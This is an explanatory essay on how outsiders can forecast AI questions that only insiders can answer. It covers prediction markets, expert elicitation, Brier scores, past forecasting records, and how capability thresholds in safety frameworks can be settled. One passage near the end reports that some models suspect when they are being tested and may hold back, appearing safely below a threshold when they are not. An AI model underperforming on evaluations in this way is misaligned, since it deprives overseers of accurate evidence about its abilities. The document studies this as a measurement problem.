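# Forecasting AI questions that only insiders can answer: prediction markets, expert elicitation and mandated disclosure

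## What makes an AI question one that only insiders can answer?

An insider-only question is one whose answer depends mainly on information held by a few people inside an organisation. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises many such questions because the companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier models, test them in private and use some only within the company. For example, the developer holds most of the evidence on whether a new model could help someone make a biological weapon, a question that matters to everyone.

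One such question is whether a named developer will have, by a given date, a model that meets the developer's own threshold for automating AI research. The answer matters a great deal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, warns in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that automated AI research could speed up AI progress so much that all the other dangers the company plans for would arrive very quickly.

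Outsiders can seek such an answer in three main ways. In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of its probability. Structured expert elicitation uses a fixed procedure to collect and combine experts' probability estimates. Under mandated disclosure, the law requires a developer to give specified information to a regulator or the public.

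The "threshold" in the question is a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said in advance that it will add safeguards or stop. Developers set out these thresholds in published policies called safety frameworks. Twelve companies published such frameworks after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Anthropic's is the Responsible Scaling Policy. In the version that took effect in July 2026, a model meets the threshold for AI research if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic itself decides whether either condition is met.

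### What insiders can see

An insider may know that colleagues already work with a stronger, unreleased model. Test scores are often private too, especially on tests that a company builds from its own work. Managers know how much computing power the next training run will get and when it should finish, and perhaps a smaller group knows when the resulting model will go on sale, if it ever does. Few people know all of this, and an engineer who runs the tests may not know the release date.

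The group of insiders is sometimes larger than the word suggests. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report, an assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and commits in its policy to sharing the unredacted version with at least 200 employees. Board members also see that version, and outside reviewers may. Everyone who sees it is an insider on any question it would answer.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August 2026, showed how far this private knowledge can exceed the public's. It described an unreleased model called "Model 2". According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company was already using Model 2 heavily for coding, for work as an autonomous agent and for generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions of models that it trains but does not intend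 to release.

One measure of the gap is CoBench, a private test in which a model must find the root cause of problems from Anthropic's own research and engineering. *国产模型紧追，Anthropic IPO前“自曝”新模型与安全事故* (吕, 2026), an article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the test has 449 problems. Model 2 scored 62.8%. Mythos 5, the strongest model that Anthropic had released, scored 50.3%, and the older Mythos Preview scored 54.8%. On a test of this size, chance shifts each score by roughly 2.4 points, so it may explain the older model's small lead over Mythos 5, but Model 2's 12.5-point lead over Mythos 5 is too large to be due to chance.

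Model 2's lead looks smaller on general ability. On Anthropic's own version of an index by the research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one scale, Model 2 scored only about 1.5 points above Mythos 5, with a wide margin of error. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz estimates that this gap equals about a month of progress and suspects that the company built Model 2 for internal tasks and left out some general skills. If so, the unreleased model had its largest lead on the work covered by the question about automated research.

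Anthropic estimates that a system able to replace its technical staff would score at least 85% on CoBench, so Model 2 was well short. But an outsider forecasting on 13 August could not have known that either, because the model, its score and the company's 85% threshold were not public.

### Four states of knowledge

No method can extract an answer that nobody has, so it matters what insiders know. A question about automated research can involve four situations.

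Sometimes a few people already know the answer. Before 14 August, for example, one well-placed, honest person could have settled whether Model 2 existed. The difficulty is getting that person to reveal what they know, by speaking or by trading, when an employment contract or the law may forbid both.

Sometimes nobody knows the answer yet, but somebody with access could find out by running a test. A model changes throughout its training, and developers test saved versions along the way. Anthropic reviews a model before staff start to use it widely, and Mowshowitz notes that most or all of the evidence for that review comes from earlier saved versions. At that point, a market or survey about the finished model would collect informed guesses. Only a test would do better, so it is more useful to require the developer to run one or let an outside body do so. Tests can also stop being informative.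 According to Axios, Anthropic wrote of Model 2 that it was less confident than in earlier reports because its most concrete task-based tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities".

Informed people also disagree on some judgements. In August, Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster but had not doubled its speed, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates frontier models, then examined a private version of the Risk Report and extensive other non-public data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

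More data from inside the company did not settle the disagreement. METR also estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's central estimate was about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range from roughly 1.3 to 3 times. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.) The threshold requires a doubling, and the range extends well to either side of that. METR wrote in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own staff and Anthropic's researchers were both very uncertain what to make of it. Anthropic (2026) had already conceded in February, on its page of policy updates, that ruling out an earlier version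 of the threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like". A panel of experts can pool such judgements and show how much they differ, but the pooled estimate is still subjective.

Finally, the answer may depend on something that has not happened yet. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic declared in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it had relied on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 (the report that a developer publishes with a model, describing its tests and risks), the company had written that it did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". As Zinner points out, the two statements are compatible,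 since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But they imply different answers to the question of whether Anthropic *has* such a model, which is partly a problem of wording.

Anthropic's expectation about future models is a forecast, because even its staff cannot look up the result of a training run that has not finished. They know the training plans and the early results, so their forecast may well be better than an outsider's.

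### Forecasts as probabilities

Even insiders are often unsure, so a useful answer is usually a probability. "There is a 60% chance that the developer will announce by 30 June that it has met the threshold" is more informative than "it may well happen", and someone can grade it afterwards.

One way to grade forecasters is by their calibration, which is how closely their stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Checking this takes many forecasts. If a forecaster gives one event a 10% chance and it happens, that proves little, since events with a true chance of 10% happen one time in ten.

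The Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier, grades each forecast separately. Write *p* for the stated probability, and let *o* be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is then

(*p* − *o*)²

and lower is better. Suppose that one forecaster gave a 10% chance that a developer would announce it had met its threshold, that another gave 60%, and that the announcement came. The scores are (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 and (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Had the announcement not come, they would have been 0.01 and 0.36. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, which makes a handy yardstick. (Brier's original formula also counts the probability of the event not happening, which doubles every figure, so scores from different studies are not always comparable.)

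The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that forecasters get the best score they can expect by stating what they really believe. If a forecaster's true belief is *q*, the expected score from stating *p* is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on what the forecaster states, and the second is smallest, at zero, when *p* equals *q*. An employee who believes the chance is 60% and says so has an expected score of 0.24. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.33.

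Calibration alone does not show the value of inside information, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated and know next to nothing. Suppose there are 100 questions about AI developers, and 50 turn out "yes". An outsider who says 50% every time is calibrated and gets a Brier score of 0.25 (lower is better). An insider says 90% on half of the questions, of which 45 turn out "yes", and 10% on the other half, of which 5 do. The insider is just as well calibrated but scores 0.09, because they can tell which questions are more likely to turn out "yes".

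### Tests of a credible estimate

An estimate on an insider-only question must be accurate to deserve the public's trust. The Brier score measures accuracy, but it can fairly compare methods only on the same questions, because hard questions give everyone worse scores. Questions about thresholds are few and take months to resolve, so any method's record on them will be short for some time. Four other properties also matter.

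An estimate has to arrive while people can still act on it. The Risk Report of 14 August described Anthropic's models as they stood on 15 July. Between regular reports, the company's policy calls for a separate analysis within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those already analysed in public. The 30 days start from the company's finding, which may come some time after staff begin to use the model. METR's review of the July models appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after the date it covered.

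Resistance to gaming means that people with a stake in the answer cannot easily skew the estimate or change the answer itself. A developer that rules on its own threshold has an obvious opportunity to do so, and it can have reasons to rule either way. Safeguards cost money, which is a reason to find that a model falls short. On the other hand, 吕 reads Anthropic's August disclosures, which came shortly before a planned sale of shares, as a signal to investors that the company was still at the front of the field. Mowshowitz expects that if a model technically crossed a threshold but seemed harmless, the developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the crossing. Individual employees can have stakes too, for instance if they bet on an announcement whose timing they influence.

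Outsiders should also be able to follow the reasoning behind an estimate and see later whether it was right. Safety frameworks are of little use for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the twelve published frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ran from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and the commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether a company had kept them. The study graded what the companies wrote, so a low score does not show that a company behaves badly. It does suggest that a forecaster who asks whether a company "met its threshold" may be unable to confirm the answer from outside.

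Finally, revealing the information could do harm. Test details can help people misuse a model, and research methods can help competitors move faster. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its conclusions about research speed, saying it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk freely. A probability or a one-line verdict reveals far less than the evidence behind it, so it is easier to release but harder to check. Readers of METR's assessment learn what reviewers with unusual access concluded, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

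## Do insiders forecast AI capabilities better than outsiders?

Outside forecasters have often been wrong about AI, usually by expecting too little. The case for consulting insiders assumes that outsiders make these errors because they lack private information, but on many questions public evidence would have corrected them. Company leaders, who see far more, have tended to expect too much.

### How outsiders have done

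In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, launched a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models) by June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which contains competition maths problems, and MMLU, which contains multiple-choice exam questions from school to postgraduate level. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) that the first year's results on both lay in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. He had thought their MATH forecasts bold, and suspected that the typical AI researcher would have done even worse.

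The 169 participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament included experts on the subjects in question and superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament, and its paper *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (2025) scores the first 38 of the 172 questions to resolve. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the actual results on four AI tests, and experts had given 24.6%. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and carbon capture, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general.

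*Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) reports a study in which the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory experiments. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduces the regular surveys of computer scientists, economists, superforecasters and the public that the institute has run since mid-2025. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people, most of whom had some experience in AI and expected fast progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* (2026) compares their forecasts with the outcomes.

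| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best MATH score by June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Best MMLU score by June 2022 | Steinhardt's contest | 57% | 68% |
| AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2022 tournament (Forecasting Research Institute) | 2.3% chance (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | Happened in July 2025 |
| AI matches top virology team | Biological risk study (Forecasting Research Institute) | Mostly after 2030 | Happened by April 2025 |
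| Best score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths, by end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents (Epoch AI) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | 421 survey respondents (Epoch AI) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

More recent forecasts show the same pattern. Todd (2026) reviewed predictions about the previous 18 months in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

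### Where public evidence was enough

The second year of Steinhardt's contest tested how well an outsider could forecast without inside information. In July 2022 Steinhardt published forecasts of the MATH and MMLU records for June 2023 and explained the reasoning behind them. Steinhardt reported in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that both results fell comfortably within the predicted range. The crowd on the public forecasting site Metaculus did slightly better. The contest's professionals forecast a month later, when they could have read those forecasts and the reasoning, but still missed badly on MMLU.

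Some forecasters had not caught up with published results. In the first stage of the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the MATH record would exceed 55% by 2024. Google's Minerva had just raised the record from about 7% to 50%. Steinhardt suggests that the AI experts may have done better simply because they had noticed Minerva, which came out close to the deadline.

Around the start of 2025, the 421 people in the AI Digest survey forecast the year-end FrontierMath score, and their median was almost exactly right. Todd joined the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in August 2025 and forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which was higher than most of the panel. The panel therefore expected less progress over a longer period than the survey group did, despite having more months of public data. By September 2026 the actual score was 94%. Some of the 421 may have worked at AI companies,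 but private access is unlikely to explain why their median was so accurate.

Todd's explanation is that AI progress had sped up in 2024, but it was unclear whether the faster pace would last. Todd therefore set many forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one, and the new one continued. Outsiders could have chosen the faster trend without secret information, although company staff might have had better reason to be confident in it.

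Trends are hard to beat in general. Across the 38 resolved questions of the 2022 tournament, individual participants did worse than a formula that simply extended the current trend, and even the median of their forecasts did not clearly outperform it. (This partly reflects the questions, many of which concerned things that change slowly.)

Forecasters could not have learned from AI companies' 2024 accounts that revenue would grow almost fivefold in the following year. Inside knowledge might have corrected the starting figure in the AI Digest survey, which gave respondents an outdated $4.7 billion when the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. But Epoch AI calculates that, with the correct starting figure, the growth rates respondents expected would have produced a forecast of about $19 billion at the high end, still far below the actual $30.4 billion.

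### Where inside knowledge would have helped

Inside knowledge is most useful in the weeks or months between a result and its publication. Google released Minerva's score on the day the 2022 MATH question closed. If it had waited one more day, the record would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. Google staff who knew both the score and the release date could have predicted the outcome almost perfectly. But the contest's forecasters gave their answers in 2021, most of a year before that result.

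In a comment on Steinhardt's second report, a participant in both forecasting contests wrote that they had skipped the MMLU question because they had known GPT-4's result "many months before the public". GPT-4, an OpenAI model, set the MMLU record for June 2023, so their forecast would have been excellent, but it would have revealed a confidential result.

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how quickly such gaps now appear. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The set had only 15 problems, so the model solved just five, but the forecast for 2026 was still far too low, and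 OpenAI's own testers would have been less surprised by the result.

In spring 2026 the panel forecast the time horizon measured by METR, the evaluation organisation that reviewed Anthropic's Risk Report. The time horizon is the length of software task, in hours of work for a human expert, that an AI can complete with a given success rate. When the survey opened on 20 April, the record at an 80% success rate was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, which implies a doubling about every seven months. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that METR published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos on 8 May, three days before the survey closed. Anyone who had seen that measurement early had a large advantage. But Todd, who had not seen it, had forecast about six hours, which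 still looked on track in October.

The closest match to an insider-only question comes from the AI Digest survey, which asked whether OpenAI would raise its own ratings of its models' dangers during 2025. The median respondent gave a 60% chance of a rise for cybersecurity, 65% for models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. Those forecasts have an average Brier score of about 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Three questions are very few, but they suggest that public knowledge was of little use to the outsiders.

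Epoch AI found that respondents missed on weapons because they thought OpenAI would be reluctant to report a higher risk and because they underestimated how much a model could help people with only basic training. Staff who ran the tests had better evidence on the second point. In February 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for its "deep research" tool that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats.

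The virology forecasts went wrong for a similar reason. Someone had to give OpenAI's o3 the test to learn that it could match the top virologists, and only OpenAI and the people it had given early access could do that before o3 came out in April 2025.

Good test scores can also mislead forecasters, including the insiders who see them first. The non-profit Active Site ran a trial in which 153 novices spent eight weeks attempting laboratory tasks needed to reconstruct a virus, some with AI models and some with only the internet. Before the results came out, 77 superforecasters and experts predicted them. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with AI to complete all three core tasks. Only 5.2% did, compared with 6.6% of those without AI. The virologists were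 furthest off, with a median of 40%, and the superforecasters were closest, with 16%. An AI developer's staff who had seen their model outscore virologists on a written test might well have overestimated the novices' success as the virologists did.

### What company leaders predicted

Leaders of AI companies know about unreleased models, so their forecasts should be a good test of the value of private information. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. The website AI Forecast Ledger marks this as missed in *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025, and Elon Musk, whose company develops the Grok models, predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of that year. The site marks both predictions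 as missed. It had settled five forecasts by September 2026, and only one was correct, that AI would win a gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad.

Todd judges the leaders more kindly, finding them only a little too optimistic. He argues that a reader who took "in six months" to mean "in six to 18 months" would have done well. Amodei's forecast only just fits that rule. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, an Infobae report from October 2026, cites a securities filing for the figure, which covers the company's own code contributions. September 2026 was 18 months after the prediction. However, the prediction was about code in general, and the figure covers one unusually keen user of AI.

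The two verdicts differ mainly in how they judge forecasts that come true late. A forecast that comes true a year late is wrong on a yes-or-no question with a deadline, but it may still be more useful than one that is decades off. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open maths problem on the level of the seven Millennium Prize problems was around 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. Even Todd had given this only a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

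Forecasts about automated research are harder to grade. In October 2025 Altman set OpenAI the goal of building an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and a true AI researcher by March 2028. He did not specify a test for intern level, so outsiders have no agreed way to judge whether OpenAI has met the first date. That date is also a target, and OpenAI can shift money and computing power towards meeting it.

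Former insiders have made more detailed forecasts. The scenario *AI 2027*, which a group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published in April 2025, describes a rapid path to superhuman AI. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) estimates that events have moved about 70–90% as fast as the scenario. The group underestimated revenue. According to Todd, it forecast that the largest AI company would be earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of about $65 billion.

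None of this shows how much the private information contributed. Leaders choose which predictions to make, rarely attach probabilities, and benefit when investors and recruits expect fast progress. AI Forecast Ledger selects "the loudest public predictions", so its sample is probably more extreme than what leaders usually say. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, so the staff would lean towards early dates even if they learned nothing there. In a period when AI advanced faster than most people expected, anyone who leaned that way would look well informed. A fair test would put the same questions to staff and outsiders on the same day, ask both for probabilities, and include questions where progress might be slower than expected.

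### Amateurs against intelligence analysts

One comparison of insiders and outsiders comes from forecasting world politics. From 2011 to 2015, the research arm of the US intelligence agencies ran a forecasting tournament. The winning team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers. In 2013, the *Washington Post* columnist David Ignatius reported that the project's best forecasters were about 30% more accurate than intelligence analysts who could read intercepted messages and other secret material. Many people have since repeated the claim as proof that skill matters more than access to secret information.

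*Assessing the Accuracy of Geopolitical Forecasts from the US Intelligence Community's Prediction Market* (Goldstein et al., 2015) compared forecasts by volunteers in the Good Judgment Project with prices in an internal market where analysts with security clearances traded. The project's best method of combining its forecasts was clearly more accurate than the market.

In *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022), Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin disputed the usual reading. They pointed out that the project combined its forecasts with a formula that gave more weight to better forecasters, while the analysts used a market with little trading. When the volunteers also used a market, they did about as well as the analysts. Much of the gap may therefore have come from how each side combined its forecasts.

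Even so, access to secrets gave the analysts no visible advantage. One reason may be that they traded too little for the price to reflect what they knew. Another is that many questions about elections, wars and treaties depend on decisions that nobody has made yet, so no secret file contains the answer. The result applies best to AI questions that nobody can answer yet, such as whether a model still in training will reach a threshold. It is weak evidence about questions that someone can already answer, such as whether an unreleased model has passed a test.

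### What AI forecasters add

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best human forecasters on ordinary questions. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test on questions about world events and statistics. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026), it found several systems statistically level with superforecasters, although it last collected the human forecasts in 2024. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that in a newer head-to-head contest on Metaculus, ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be chance. The gap was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025.

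AI forecasting systems are also quick and cheap. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes asking one system how likely it was that the US rate of respiratory infections such as colds would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, citing 212 sources, after five minutes and at a cost of $8. A human superforecaster gave 5–10%. At that price, anyone can get a competent assessment of the public evidence on almost any question about an AI developer.

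Such a system still cannot read test results that the developer has not published, and it may add little to what the public already knows. *Beyond Brier* (2026), a preprint from the forecasting company Vaticinus, measured how much information AI forecasts add to the public price in an active prediction market. Over 25 rounds of ForecastBench, from July 2024 to May 2026, the amount stayed close to zero and did not grow with model size. Superforecasters added at least ten times as much, but only one round had published human forecasts.

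Scientific advances resemble insider-only questions more closely, because the decisive evidence often stays in the laboratory until publication. Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, tested six models on advances published after the models' training data ended. The best model chose the correct technical approach from four options 79% of the time. But on whether an advance would happen by a given date, no model was right more than 53% of the time, and always answering "no" would have scored 57%. Extra background from before the training cutoff improved the forecasts but did not close the gap. When asked for a date, all six models were too late on average, by between five months and three years. The study used general-purpose models, the newest being GPT-5.4, so today's specialised forecasting systems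 may do better.

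## How can a question about a capability threshold be settled?

Every forecast needs a settlement rule, which fixes in advance what counts as "yes", what evidence will decide the question and by what date. Without one, a prediction market cannot pay its traders and nobody can calculate a Brier score. The rule for an election is easy to write, because officials count the votes and publish the totals. The rule for a capability threshold is harder to write, because the developer defines the threshold, runs the tests and chooses whether to announce the result.

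The simplest rule is to wait for the developer's announcement, but the forecast then covers the company's behaviour as well as its model. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has crossed a threshold. If it has, there is a 60% chance that the developer will say so before the deadline. If it has not, there is still a 5% chance of an announcement, perhaps out of caution. The chance of an announcement is then

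0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.325

A market price of 32.5 cents for a contract that pays $1 would exactly match the probability of the announcement, but anyone who read it as the probability that the model had crossed the threshold would underestimate the true figure of 50%.

### How developers word their thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows that even a detailed definition can require a lot of judgement. In its threshold for automated AI research, the cost of replacing the company's researchers counts as competitive if it is within a factor of five. The doubled pace of progress is measured against the fastest pace the company has seen over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If a normal year brings three times as much computing power and algorithms three times as efficient, the combined gain is ninefold, and fitting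 two such years into one would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

OpenAI and Google DeepMind chose different criteria. The table uses OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* as of April 2025 and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* as of September 2025.

| Developer | Threshold for AI research | Terms that need judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Models could replace all research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or the company observes or expects a doubled pace of progress, plausibly because of automation | "expect", "plausible", "substantially attributable" |
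| OpenAI ("High" level) | The model has the same effect as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | "equivalent", "highly performant" |
| Google DeepMind (automation level) | The model could do all the work of any Google team that is improving AI, at roughly the same total cost | "fully automate", "approximately comparable" |

A question about whether "a leading developer" has crossed "its threshold for AI research" covers quite different events, because developers set different thresholds. A model that did researchers' work at three times their cost could meet Anthropic's cost limit but not Google DeepMind's. OpenAI's "High" level is lower than both, since it describes giving every researcher an assistant, which is much less than replacing them.

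A question with a numerical threshold can also be hard to settle. In August 2026 Anthropic wrote that its leading indicators pointed to a speed-up "by less than a factor of 2". According to Zinner, METR calculated that the figures in the private version of the same Risk Report implied a factor of 1.97. Both statements can be true, but if the threshold were exactly 2, the answer would depend on a difference of 0.03, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in METR's own later estimate.

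### The Claude Opus 4 decision

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). Its policy at the time required those safeguards for models that had passed a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their use suggests, but does not prove, that Opus 4 had crossed that threshold.

Anthropic wrote in its *System Card* (2025) for Opus 4 that it had "not yet determined" whether the model had definitively passed the threshold, and called the safeguards a "precautionary, provisional action". It took this precaution because, since October 2024, its policy had required a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold, and Anthropic could not simply rely on a fixed list of tests. Opus 4 had done better than earlier models on tasks about acquiring viruses and had worried the experts who tested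 it. Anthropic could rule out the need for the next level, ASL-4, but not for ASL-3.

Suppose a forecaster in a prediction market had put an 80% probability on Anthropic having a model past this threshold by 31 May 2025. Three reasonable settlement rules would each have given a different result.

| Settlement rule | Result | Brier score for the 80% forecast (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic states that a model has crossed the threshold | No | 0.64 |
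| Anthropic applies the safeguards that the threshold requires | Yes | 0.04 |
| Evidence available by the deadline shows whether a model has the ability | Undecided, so the question is void | None |

With the same belief about the same model, the forecaster scores badly under one rule and well under another. The rule about the model's actual ability comes closest to what the public wants to know, but nobody could have applied it. It would have been better to ask about the announcement and the safeguards separately. Prices of 20% for the announcement and 70% for the safeguards, for example, would have shown that traders expected Anthropic to add safeguards before it was sure the model had crossed the threshold.

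Safeguards have since become weaker evidence that a threshold has been crossed. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the original 2023 policy paired each capability level with required protections. Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not promise to follow alone. It can also start on its plans before a threshold is met. Its measures for the AI research threshold include a set of ambitious security research projects, which it announced on 2 April 2026 that it had launched. It did not declare the threshold met until November, so a rule that treated the projects as proof would have settled the question as "yes" seven months too soon.

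### When the developer changes the wording

In January 2026, a forecaster might have opened a question about "AI R&D-4", Anthropic's threshold for the ability to fully automate entry-level research work. On 10 February, the company ruled that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) dropped that threshold and instead used the test of whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

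Readers could take that to mean doubling either overall progress or researchers' productivity. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant overall progress. It called the update minor, but the two readings are far apart, according to an estimate in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that faster research improves algorithms but does not speed up the supply of computing power. For overall progress to double, algorithms must therefore improve perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. If labour and computing power matter equally, the pace of algorithmic progress rises only with the square root of labour, so researchers must work four to nine times as fast. A question based on the productivity reading could have settled "yes"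 long before one based on overall progress.

Anthropic revised the threshold again on 8 July to make clear that it is not met if AI greatly speeds up research but other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. By then the baseline had changed from the pace of 2018 to 2024 to the fastest sustained pace without significant help from AI. Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, so the baseline may now include that faster pace, which would make the threshold harder to meet.

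A revision can broaden a threshold in one respect and narrow it in another. The February policy's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons covered models able to give significant help with weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In May, Anthropic extended it to weapons about as damaging as COVID-19, but only where the model could stand in for scarce, world-leading experts. Someone who had bet on "yes" in March would have struggled to tell whether the change had helped them.

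If a developer rewords a capability threshold while a question about it is open, the question can keep the old wording, adopt the new wording or be cancelled. Keeping the old wording preserves the question's meaning, but the developer will probably stop reporting against that wording. If the question adopts the new wording, traders have to predict how the developer will word its policy as well as what its models can do, and the developer can change the result with an edit. Cancelling the question and refunding everyone is fair to traders, but it discards the forecasts, and a developer could get an awkward question cancelled by revising its policy.

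Keeping the old wording seems the best default, provided the question quotes it in full and names someone other than the developer to apply it. Anthropic, at least, makes changes easy to find by publishing a log and marked-up copies. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had weakened over time, and warned that without such logs outsiders cannot easily tell a sensible update from a retreat.

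### Other ways to settle the question

A question tied to a public benchmark avoids most arguments about wording, because an outside body sets the problems and the developer cannot redefine the score. But such a question can go from ambitious to useless in little more than a year. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the benchmark's hardest set of problems, was about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025. In September 2026, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

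Benchmarks also measure something other than the threshold. The models scored well on written virology tests, but the novices gained nothing measurable from AI in the laboratory. Public scores usually cover released models, while many insider-only questions are about unreleased ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for METR that the abilities that matter for AI research are becoming harder to measure.

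Some models now suspect when they are being tested, which makes any result harder to interpret. A model that holds back during a test may look safely below a threshold when it is not. In its August Risk Report, Anthropic listed as a limitation that models might suspect testing more often than it believed. It argued that this awareness only partly undermines its tests of whether models behave as intended. Mowshowitz thinks the damage could be much greater, especially if a model is dangerous.

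An outside evaluator can weigh evidence that no single score captures. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covered the report of February 2026, found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. This finding was about Anthropic's argument, so the risk could still have been very low. METR's later finding that it was "plausible" that the July models had crossed the threshold would not settle a yes-or-no question either. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards "no" for July. Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted evidence, concluded in November that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

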